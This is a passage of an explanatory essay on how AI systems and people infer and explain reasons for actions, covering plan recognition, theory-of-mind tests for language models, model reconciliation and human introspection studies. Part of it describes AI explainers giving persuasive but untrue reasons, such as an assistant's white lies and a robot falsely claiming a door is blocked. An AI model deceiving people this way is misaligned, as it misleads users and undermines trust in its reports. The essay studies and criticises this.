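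Ramírez and Geffner tried this in six simulated domains, including two in which the agents followed wasteful plans. When the program used a planner that found optimal plans, the true goal was always among those it ranked highest once it had seen half of an agent's actions.

Lorini objects that plan recognition, as a way for Rob to learn about Ann's mind, attributes goals but no other mental states and assumes that people always carry out optimal plans. The probabilistic version avoids the second problem, but it still assumes that both agent and observer know the initial situation completely. An observer using it on the hungry student would presumably conclude that he wanted Korean food and took a strange route to get it. Lorini would prefer Rob to learn rules about Ann through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that best account for a set of examples. Such rules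 would fit easily into Rob's other reasoning. But if Rob used a rule such as "Ann cycles unless it is wet or hot" to predict what she will do, he still wouldn't know whether she avoids the heat for comfort or for her health.

### Why does the other agent have that intention?

Once Rob knows that Ann intends to save money, it can still ask why she has that intention. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, sketch a logic that can extend an explanation to the causes of an intention. In this logic, an action explains an outcome if it is a cause of the outcome, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome.

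Their example is a drone that usually flies to its destination via a certain waypoint. After take-off, a controller tells it there is a thunderstorm at that waypoint and asks it to visit another one instead. The immediate explanation for why the drone visited the new waypoint is that it flew there. It flew there because it intended to visit that waypoint, and it intended to do so because the controller had asked it to.

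In this logic, the request is the only cause of the drone's new intention, although most people would mention the storm first. The drones in this model adopt any goal that another agent requests, so this one would have changed its route even without the warning. The warning only made the drone give up its plan to visit the usual waypoint. The logic also doesn't specify how an observer recognises the drone's intention, and assumes that a separate component supplies it. A method like Ramírez and Geffner's could serve as that component.

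### Agents whose workings nobody can see

All these methods need a model of how the other agent chooses. If that agent is a program that learned by trial and error, an observer may have only recordings of its behaviour from which to build the model. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues studied such agents in the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions into pots and deliver the soup.

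The researchers recorded 1,500 games for each graph and described every moment by a few facts, such as what the cook was holding and whether the soup was ready. They then counted how often each such state led to each action and each next state. The resulting network of states and probabilities is a policy graph. A person proposes desires the agent might have, such as delivering soup. The method measures the agent's intention to deliver soup in a given state as the probability that it will later do so. If this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the method attributes the intention to the agent. The method can then explain an action by how much it raises that probability.

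A low threshold lets the method explain more of an agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions it attributes then go unfulfilled. With a threshold of 0.5, the method in the best case attributed an intention to an agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with 91% probability. In a different kitchen, the method found an intention only 15% of the time for cooks that specialised in delivering soup. The lack of an attributable intention was sometimes informative, as when one cook had none for about 80 steps because its partner had not passed it a plate.

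Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested a cook that chose its moves at random. Very rarely, the method attributed intentions to this cook when it was standing where random moves would probably deliver the soup. This shows that the method treats being likely to do something as intending to do it. The method can also miss real intentions. The hungry student never gets his Mexican food, so the method, applied to a policy graph of his lunch breaks, would not attribute to him an intention to eat it. An observer has to represent an agent's mistake to explain an action that fails because of it.

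An agent can also apply this kind of inference to itself. *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that fetches apples or pears and estimates which of the two an onlooker thinks it wants. In one run, its goal was pears, but it first moved towards the apples. It estimated that the onlooker would think it wanted apples, and changed this estimate only when it turned away from them. Fukuchi and colleagues point out that an agent trained as theirs was has no explicit record of what it intends. If it used this estimate to answer "why did you go that way?", it would be giving an others-explanation of itself, and that explanation would have been wrong during the first part of the run.

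### Can language models do it?

A language model asked why Ann drove to work will offer reasons, though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining each other's actions, and it could have learned from them either how to infer reasons or just what such explanations usually sound like.

Early tests came from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally now has a false belief will expect her to look in the basket. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the debate that followed when models began to pass. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making a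 container transparent, and models often failed to adjust. Other researchers replied that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model may understand beliefs and still not realise that a person can see into a transparent bag.

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests whether a model can identify what a person believes and use that to predict and judge their behaviour. For example, a story might say that the milk in a carton has gone sour and that Ann carries the carton to the till. The model then has to answer whether Ann is likely to know that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "notices", which would let a model answer by matching keywords. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), leading models correctly answered more than 95%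 of the questions about awareness, but fewer than 50% of those about behaviour and fewer than 25% of those about reasonableness.

The behaviour question has two options, so random guessing would have scored at least as well. Scores below 25% on reasonableness are too low to be explained by guessing and suggest that the models judged the character as if she knew what the reader knows. *SimpleToM* was first published in 2024, and newer models may well do better.

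The gap matters for explanation because inverse planning depends on predicting behaviour. Rob could infer that Ann was probably saving money only because it could predict that this motive would make her more likely to cycle. A model that can identify a belief but can't predict what someone with that belief would do lacks the probabilities it needs to infer the reasons for an action.

### Games that need a model of the other player

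Story-based tests examine a model's statements about minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls what these tests measure literal theory of mind and distinguishes it from functional theory of mind, which means acting in line with what one has worked out about someone else. Two studies from 2026 used games to test functional theory of mind.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for two players, both run by the same language model. Each player has a profession, and the two must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. A baker and a chemist, for instance, might see "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "time". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other, and both players are told who knows what.

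| What the players know | Best choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Mixture", which suits both | Nearly always succeeded | Succeeded less than half the time |
| Only the baker knows the other's profession | "Molecule", since the chemist knows nothing about the baker | Nearly always succeeded | Succeeded about 20–30% of the time |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Time", which suits neither | Struggled unless told to consider what the other player knew | Succeeded 10–30% of the time with that instruction, almost never without it |

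When only one player knew both professions, failures came mostly from that player, who did not account for what the other didn't know. More generally, models often confused what they knew with what their partner knew, which looks like the same mistake as in the sour milk story. An explainer that makes this mistake will give the wrong reasons whenever the other person lacked some information.

The study tested 14 models, but 12 were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how most leading systems would perform. It also used only ten pairs of professions. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios it was tested on, which could have helped it find the expected word.

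*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to its estimate of what the employee expected. Over 150 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 0.533 points per round as the employee, not significantly different from the human average of 0.545. The older GPT-4.1 earned 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before each choice.

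The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names so that models could not rely on habits from their training text. The three opponents were programs that each reasoned to a fixed depth. The simplest did not reason about the player's thinking, while the most sophisticated considered what the player thought about it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. In 2024 Lorini denied that ChatGPT had any understanding of the intention behind a user's words. GPT-5's results make it harder to believe that such systems can't take account of other minds at all, though they don't test Lorini's claim directly.

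But a model can score well in the employee game without understanding its opponent. A DeepSeek model raised its earnings from 0.359 to 0.502 points when asked to predict the employer's moves, although its predictions were no better than chance. Without this prompt it had shirked in almost every round, so it may have gained just by becoming less predictable. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the prompt, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

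Sohail and colleagues inferred how the players reasoned by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to their choices, which is itself a kind of inverse planning. In rock-paper-scissors, two accounts of GPT-5's reasoning fitted its choices equally well, and the researchers preferred the simpler one. Their method has the same limit as Rob's, since more than one process can produce the same moves.

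### Learned patterns or a model of minds?

Sceptics argue that a model can pass these tests by exploiting patterns in text. For example, in stories where an object is moved while a character is away, the character usually looks for it in its old place, and a model can learn this without representing anyone's beliefs. Testing the model on new stories only partly answers this objection, because those stories may follow the same pattern.

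Shortcuts are less likely to work in games, because the right move depends on what the particular opponent knows or has just done. But they can still work. Rocca and colleagues found that when both players knew both professions, some models succeeded by word association, without reasoning about the other player. These models tended to do worse across the three versions of the game. Word association is little use when the players have different information, so a model that succeeds in all three versions is probably doing more than associating words.

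Other researchers have looked inside the models for representations of belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained simple classifiers that could read from the models' activations both what the character believed and what was actually true. When the researchers altered the activations along the directions that the classifiers had found, the models' answers changed, even on kinds of task that the classifiers had not been trained on. This suggests that the models use these representations to answer, and that they are not merely a by-product of reading the story.

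Relying on cues doesn't distinguish language models from people either, since the crude rule about movement predicted people's judgements about the hungry student's beliefs as well as the full model did. It matters more whether an explainer's attributions change when the facts change and stay the same when only the wording does. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the prompt, the models' internal representation of what was actually true stayed fairly stable, but their representation of the character's belief shifted even with changes that should have made no difference. A model like this could explain Ann's drive correctly when Rob's operator phrases the question one way, and attribute a different belief to her when he rephrases it.

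## How must an explanation fit the beliefs of the person who hears it?

Once Rob has worked out why it sent a message, or why Ann drove, it still has to choose what to say. In Shvo and colleagues' story of the wet floor, Bob knew about the hole in the roof but slept through the rain in a windowless room. Tom came home in the rain but had been away when the others found the hole. Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom that there is a hole in the roof, because each man already knows the other fact.

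### Explaining as changing what someone believes

Shvo and colleagues define explanation through belief revision, the way someone's beliefs change when they accept new information. Write B(i, b) for "agent i believes b", and [a]ᵢ c for "c is true once i has revised their beliefs by a". Then:

> a explains b to i if [a]ᵢ (B(i, b) and not B(i, contradiction))

In words, after accepting a, the listener believes b and their beliefs are still consistent. The paper abbreviates this as Expl(i, a, b), so Expl(Bob, rain, wet floor) is true.

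Tom starts out believing that the roof is sound, so he has to give up that belief to accept Mary's explanation. Many older logical accounts would not count her sentence as an explanation because it contradicts what he believes. Halpern and Pearl's definition would also exclude it, because the listener must consider an explanation possible beforehand.

Mary cannot inspect Tom's mind, so she has to rely on a subjective version:

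> a explains b to j from i's perspective if B(i, Expl(j, a, b))

This can be true when Expl(j, a, b) is false, in which case Mary expects her explanation to work and it doesn't.

Taken literally, the definition counts too many statements as explanations. "The floor is wet" explains the wet floor to Bob, because accepting the sentence makes him believe it. If the listener already believes b, almost any remark counts as an explanation. Ann has just read Rob's temperature message when she asks about it, so if she accepted "Paris is in France", she would still believe that Rob sent the message, and her beliefs would be consistent. A natural repair is to require that the explanation cite a cause and that it would have led her to expect the message if she hadn't seen it.

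### When a model of the listener is unnecessary, and when it is wrong

Mary doesn't need a model of her listener if the listener shares her beliefs and would revise them as she would. Having the same beliefs now is not enough. If two neighbours both think the roof is sound but only one trusts Mary, telling them about the hole explains the wet floor only to the neighbour who trusts her. Mary may also share all of a listener's beliefs without realising it, and then she has no particular reason to assume that an explanation that satisfies her will satisfy them.

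She could also tell everybody that it rained and that there is a hole, without working out who lacks which fact. This is easy with two facts, but a full account of a robot's plan might contain hundreds.

If Mary's model of Bob is wrong, her explanation can fail in several ways. If she forgets that he saw the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which only wastes words. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him about the hole and leaves out the rain. What she says is true and part of the cause, but Bob still doesn't know why the floor is wet. If she thinks he has already noticed the floor, she says nothing. Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer whose explanation fails should ask the listener questions and correct its model.

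Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri, in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, describe a simulated robot that uses such a model to explain its own behaviour. Its owner asks for a cookbook that she believes is in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds the book in the living room, and she asks why the robot went there. The robot looks for beliefs of hers that conflict with its own and concern what she asked about. It tells her that it found the book in the living room, perhaps because somebody had moved it from the kitchen. It doesn't mention that the box contained a crossword puzzle until she asks.

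This corrects her mistake, but it isn't quite the robot's reason. The robot learned that the book was in the living room only by going there. It presumably went because it was still looking for the book, which was missing from the box. Searching for differences between the explainer's beliefs and the listener's identifies what the listener doesn't know, which may not be why the explainer acted.

### Correcting someone's picture of a plan

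In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed a related method for robots that plan. A robot picks the optimal plan according to its own model of what its actions require and achieve. An observer with a different model may think a better plan was available. The robot explains its choice by finding the smallest set of corrections to her model that makes its plan optimal there too. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model.

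Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm before it can drive. It needs to carry a block across a room:

Suppose a robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move, and put down the block. A person expects the same plan without the arm tuck. The explanation for her is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked.

The robot's plan has four steps and hers has three. Once she accepts the explanation, her plan no longer works, and no plan in her revised model has fewer than four steps.

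She also doesn't know that the robot must lower its torso before moving, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The shortest explanation leaves out both facts. But if she later hears only that the torso must be down, the plan will look wrong to her again, because it will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else she learns about the robot's model. In this example, that explanation consists of the two facts about the torso.

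Finding the shortest explanation can take a long time, because the program may have to try many combinations of corrections. Ten differences between the models give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and for each one the program tries, it has to check whether a better plan exists. On one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The method also assumes that the robot knows the observer's model exactly, and that she can work out the best plan as well as the robot can.

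People seem able to use such explanations. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), 27 participants supervised a simulated rescue robot using an outdated map of a damaged building. After the robot corrected their map, they mostly judged correctly whether its route was the best. In another experiment, participants had to explain routes themselves. Most listed every difference between the maps, but those told to be brief mostly gave only the minimal corrections.

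A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the observer expects, but this can make its plans much less efficient. In the 2018 study, the robot's best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that already looked best on the participant's map had a plan cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these expected plans about a third of the time.

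Model reconciliation shows that a plan was good given the robot's model, but this may not be why the robot chose it. If the factory had programmed Fetch to tuck its arm before every action, the same explanation would still correctly justify the plan, but Fetch would have tucked its arm because of that programming.

### Planning what to say

Cognitive planning treats speaking as a kind of action and searches for a series of statements that will put the listener in a certain state of mind. In *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning*, Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues (2021) give the program information, including information about the listener's mind; a list of statements it could make; and a goal, such as getting the listener to intend to do something. A solution is a sequence of statements after which the program can infer that it has reached the goal.

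In the paper's example, a user has to take up a sport on her doctor's advice. She wants one that takes place on land, is moderately intense and isn't played only indoors. If it is expensive, she also wants to be able to play it alone and in a team. The program tells her, one fact at a time, that tennis is moderately dangerous, takes place on land, is moderately intense, can be played indoors or outdoors, can be played alone or in a team, and finally that it is ideal for her. She now has a justified belief that tennis is ideal for her, and the paper counts this belief as a potential intention to play.

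The program must mention a sport's danger before its other features, can call a sport ideal only after giving her the grounds for thinking so, and can't say anything it doesn't believe. The framework assumes that she trusts the program and that new information only adds to her beliefs, so it could not yet handle someone like Tom, who has to give up a false belief first.

Fernandez Davila and colleagues also show that checking whether a formula in their restricted logic can be true is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Planning is probably harder, because the statements have to work in every situation compatible with the program's information. The paper proves that planning belongs to a class called Σ₂ᴾ. Roughly, a computer could solve it by guessing a plan and then checking whether any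 possible situation would make it fail, which is a single NP-type question. The plan never has to be longer than the list of available statements, because repeating one adds nothing.

Lorini later described the problem as complete for this class, meaning as hard as anything in it, but the 2021 proof shows only that it is no harder than the hardest problems in the class. In practice, a program can pass such questions to a SAT solver, a standard tool that is often fast. More expressive versions can be much harder. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists one kind of planning about beliefs that is undecidable, so no program could always tell whether a plan exists. These results concern only the difficulty of finding a plan, and a program with a wrong model of the listener could quickly find a plan that fails.

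### One reason, several wordings

Explaining can itself be a goal of cognitive planning. What Rob should say to explain its temperature message depends on where the listener starts:

| Listener | What the listener already believes | What Rob should say |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, puzzled by the message | Rob wants her to cycle | It thinks that heat puts her off |
| Ann, mistaken about the message | Rob sends a weather report every morning | It sends no daily report, and it wants her to cycle |
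| Rob's operator | Rob has the goal and the belief | The cycling routine sent the message, not the one that answers requests |

These are different parts of the same true account. The vocabulary can also change. If Rob's program checks that the temperature is below 25 degrees, it can give the operator the number and tell Ann that it isn't too hot. "It's a lovely day" might persuade Ann just as well, but it would misreport Rob's reason if the program never checked whether the day was lovely.

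### From fitting to persuading

In another of Lorini's examples, Rob wants Ann to stop driving to work so that she will live more sustainably. It thinks she cares mainly about money, so it tells her that driving costs much more than cycling. This is true, and it is usually reasonable to give people arguments that matter to them. But if she then asks why Rob wants her to cycle, the answer most likely to persuade her may be that it will save her money. It would, but Rob's reason is that cycling is more sustainable.

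Shvo and colleagues' basic definition does not require an explanation to be true. Mary could explain the wet floor to Bob by saying that Tom poured water on it. They therefore define a subjectively truthful explanation, which the explainer must also believe:

> B(i, Expl(j, a, b)) and B(i, a)

For self-explanations, this condition is too weak if a is only the fact that Rob cites, because Rob believes that cycling saves money and its answer would meet it. The condition has to cover the claim that this fact is *why* Rob wants her to cycle. Lorini proposes a norm against making someone believe what one thinks is false. This norm would rule out Rob's answer but still allow Rob to mention the savings as an argument for cycling.

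A program can also steer people by leaving things out. In the sports example, football satisfies all of the user's wishes as well as tennis does. It is moderately priced, so her condition about expensive sports doesn't apply. Fernandez Davila and colleagues suggest trying the sports one after another until a plan works, so the order of the list could determine which sport she takes up. Everything the program told her would be true, but if she asked why it recommended tennis, an honest answer would have to mention the order.

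Model reconciliation could produce lies if designers no longer required corrections to agree with the robot's own model. A false correction is sometimes shorter than the true ones. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that knows you well and tells you white lies to make you eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about such lies. In their scenario, one member of a rescue team asks another why they are taking a roundabout route. The true explanation has to list several piles of rubble, but a false claim that a certain door is blocked would be enough. Participants leaned towards accepting this lie, and about 60% approved when the teammate hearing it was a robot. When they learned that the teammate would probably find out, they leaned towards approval only if the teammate was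 a robot.

The participants also judged an explanation based on a fact that the explainer had *not* used to plan the route, namely that the two halves of the building aren't connected on the upper part of the map. When both teammates were human, only 15% objected and more than half approved. Support was even stronger when a robot gave the explanation. In a rescue, it makes sense to care more about whether the route is sound than about how the robot chose it. But these results suggest that listeners may be satisfied with a good justification that played no part in the decision, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that a self-explanation is true.

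### Language models as tailors

Language models can easily rewrite an explanation for another audience, but the result doesn't always suit that audience. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Readers who didn't know the intended level identified it only about half the time, and guessing would have been right a third of the time. They mostly thought the explanations suited high-school readers. Readers were right 79% of the time about explanations that the researchers had picked from the web for 40 questions. In a second study, people judged whether explanations told them something new and connected with what they knew, and they found GPT-4's about 20% less suited to their needs than the hand-picked ones.

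The model was an early version of GPT-4, and newer ones may well do better. However, *Mind the Prompt* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations of task plans. Each explanation was written for AI experts, experts in the task's field, or non-experts. Participants identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one. In the construction task, they recognised only 36.7% of the explanations meant for non-experts.

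The model has to find out what the listener believes, which is difficult. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game in which a player must work out what someone believes and wants in order to change that person's choice. People did 11% better than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the other person's preferences were given, so that the player only had to plan, o1-preview did better than people. The researchers suggest that people know to ask about preferences.

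*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used the same kind of game with a later OpenAI model, o3.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports that people beat o3 in a tightly controlled version of a persuasion task that required reasoning about the other player's mind. But o3 matched or exceeded them at persuading real people, even though it referred less to what its listeners thought or wanted than it had in the controlled version. A model can therefore persuade someone without understanding them, and designers who reward explanations for being convincing may get ones that are neither true nor suited to the listener's beliefs.

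Some systems keep a record of the listener across conversations. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose an agent that remembers its earlier conversations with a user and estimates which of the things it knows are new to them. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives a language model a similar memory so that it can shorten explanations of things the user already knows, but the paper did not test the effect on users.

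Such a memory can also change how people behave. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user. Participants who talked to these personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the other participants.

A safer design first establishes the reasons, then fits the wording to the listener. In *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes explanations from the structured output of other explanation methods, in a style that adapts to the user's feedback. Separate checks then compare the text with that output to catch wrong numbers and missing information. Rob could likewise check its wording against its log and reject any that gives Ann a reason the log doesn't contain. The checks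 can't catch an error in the log, and a language model explaining its own answer usually has no such log.

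## Do people know their own reasons by looking inward?

If you ask Ann why she drove to work, she will usually answer at once, and with more confidence than anyone who watched her leave, even though people keep no log of their decisions. Philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of how she does this, and only one involves looking inward in anything close to the literal sense.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend that one in *Mindreading* (2003). They propose that the mind contains a simple monitoring mechanism, which takes a belief such as "it is hot" and produces the belief "I believe that it is hot". Rob does much the same when it reads an entry from its own list. The mechanism is separate from the abilities Ann uses to understand other people, but it only detects mental states, and reasoning about them still takes theory of mind. So Ann can detect that she thought it was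 hot and that she wanted to stay cool, but she has to infer that this is why she drove.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers denies that people have even this much access to their judgements and decisions. On his account, Ann attributes thoughts to herself with the same faculty she uses for other people. It draws on her behaviour and circumstances, and on things only she can sense, such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings.

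In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would, especially when their feelings are weak or ambiguous. Alison Gopnik added evidence from children in 1993. When three-year-olds open a sweet tube and find pencils, many say they had expected pencils all along. They make the same mistake about what another child will expect. Gopnik concluded that children come to understand their own beliefs and other people's through one developing theory. However, the children were reporting a belief they had already given up, so they may just have misremembered it.

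Alex Byrne's *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) develops a third account, which starts from a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not about yourself. Byrne turns this into a rule:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

To follow the rule, Ann considers whether it is hot, concludes that it is, and adds that she believes it is. She can't apply the rule without first concluding that it is hot, so her claim about her own belief is true even on a cool day. Byrne has similar rules for other attitudes. The one for desire is, roughly, to believe that you want an option if it is desirable.

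The accounts lead us to expect different mistakes:

| Account | How Ann learns what she thinks or wants | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A mechanism detects the state | Gaps and false readings, with no tendency to match an onlooker's guesses |
| Self-interpretation | She interprets her behaviour, situation, inner speech and feelings | Confident, plausible mistakes wherever this evidence misleads, often the same ones an onlooker would make |
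| Transparency | She thinks about the world | Few about present beliefs, more about past ones and about wants she doesn't find sensible |

If people monitor their own minds with a separate mechanism from the one they use to read other people's, some people should be good at one and bad at the other. Nichols and Stich argued that autism and some symptoms of schizophrenia fit this pattern, but Carruthers disputes their reading of the evidence. Most of the debate about reasons for action has relied on experiments with ordinary adults.

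### The stockings and the job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually all of them denied it, often with a worried glance.

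Other studies in the paper have the same pattern. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

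An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 is harder to dismiss, because some people saw two hints that could explain how they solved the problem. They had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many thought of swinging one of the cords only after Maier had casually set a cord moving. Some of them had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew from other trials to be useless. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

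Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about their own reasons by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have recalled why people generally enjoy parties and checked that his six worst enemies weren't there.

If people don't learn their own reasons by looking inward, an outsider should be able to identify those reasons just as well. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file answered general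 questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the details' actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so did observers, whose guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Aoki and colleagues' test for privileged access in language models uses the same principle.

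The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the spilled coffee affected any particular woman's ratings. One of them might have liked the applicant more for her clumsiness, said so truthfully, and still have been counted as wrong because most people's ratings moved the other way. Critics reanalysed the data with statistics they considered more suitable and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

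Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They questioned whether people know the process that leads from a stimulus to a response, but accepted that people know their own sensations, emotions and plans better than an observer does. A meta-analysis, *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* (2024), supports part of this concession. It concludes that people are largely aware of the attitudes that indirect psychological tests detect, though it doesn't address whether they know why they act.

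The distinction between reasons and mere causes matters here too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the decision process itself. The position of the stockings resembles the car advert that put Ann in the mood for driving. Perhaps seeing a pair last made it seem finer, and people chose it because it seemed finer. They would then have reported their reason correctly, even though their belief about the stockings was false. Or they may have simply picked the last pair and thought of its fine knit only when the interviewer asked. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody recorded what participants thought before they chose.

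### Half a brain explains the other half

Some striking evidence comes from people who had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain as a treatment for severe epilepsy. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand. Usually only the left half can speak.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a split-brain patient known as P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. Asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had seen the shovel and the pointing hand but not the snow. He made up a reason that fitted, and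 apparently didn't notice that he was guessing.

P.S. was literally in the position of an observer here. So the case shows that people can interpret their own behaviour and take the result for ordinary self-knowledge. It doesn't show that people with intact brains have no better evidence about themselves. A defender of monitoring can say that the surgery cut the monitor off from half of its input and that interpretation filled the gap. Carruthers replies that if people had two methods, we would expect them to notice sometimes which one they were using. This seems fair but not decisive, since people often can't tell whether they remember an event or have only heard about it.

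### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to get people with intact brains to give false explanations. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the other photograph.

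Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when detections revealed in a later interview were included. They did no better when the faces were less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they *would* notice such a swap.

Participants explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the unswapped ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. It can show that an individual gave a false reason, whereas the stockings experiment could show the error only across a group.

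Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up their ordinary explanations too, since the two sets of explanations looked so similar. That would need more evidence, because someone who remembers a reason and someone who invents one may well use the same number of words and sound equally sure. A few participants also remembered something of their real choice and gave reasons that fitted only the original face, saying for instance that they had chosen a woman for her smile when the picture in their hand showed a solemn one.

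The results count against the idea that people read off their reasons from a record of the decision, but they don't clearly favour self-interpretation over transparency. If transparency is right, you find out why you chose a face by looking at it and considering what is attractive about it, so you would answer just as fluently if you were holding the wrong photograph.

It is also unclear whether people really fail to notice when their choices are swapped. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought others had rated more beautiful. The computer swapped eight of their choices and showed each picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, they identified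 84%.

Ten people never objected during the experiment, but they identified swaps as accurately as the other participants did. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to inventing reasons. These invented reasons were not confabulations in the strict sense, because the speakers knew they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps, including swaps they hadn't reported. The paper treats this as evidence that they had noticed, but pupils might respond to a mismatch that never reaches awareness. Participants' own reports are better evidence. Before hearing about any manipulation, 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had struck them. In the 2005 study, the equivalent opening question would have revealed only one more detection. So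 unspoken detection probably explains many of the results from computer versions, but it is a less convincing explanation for the results of the original card trick.

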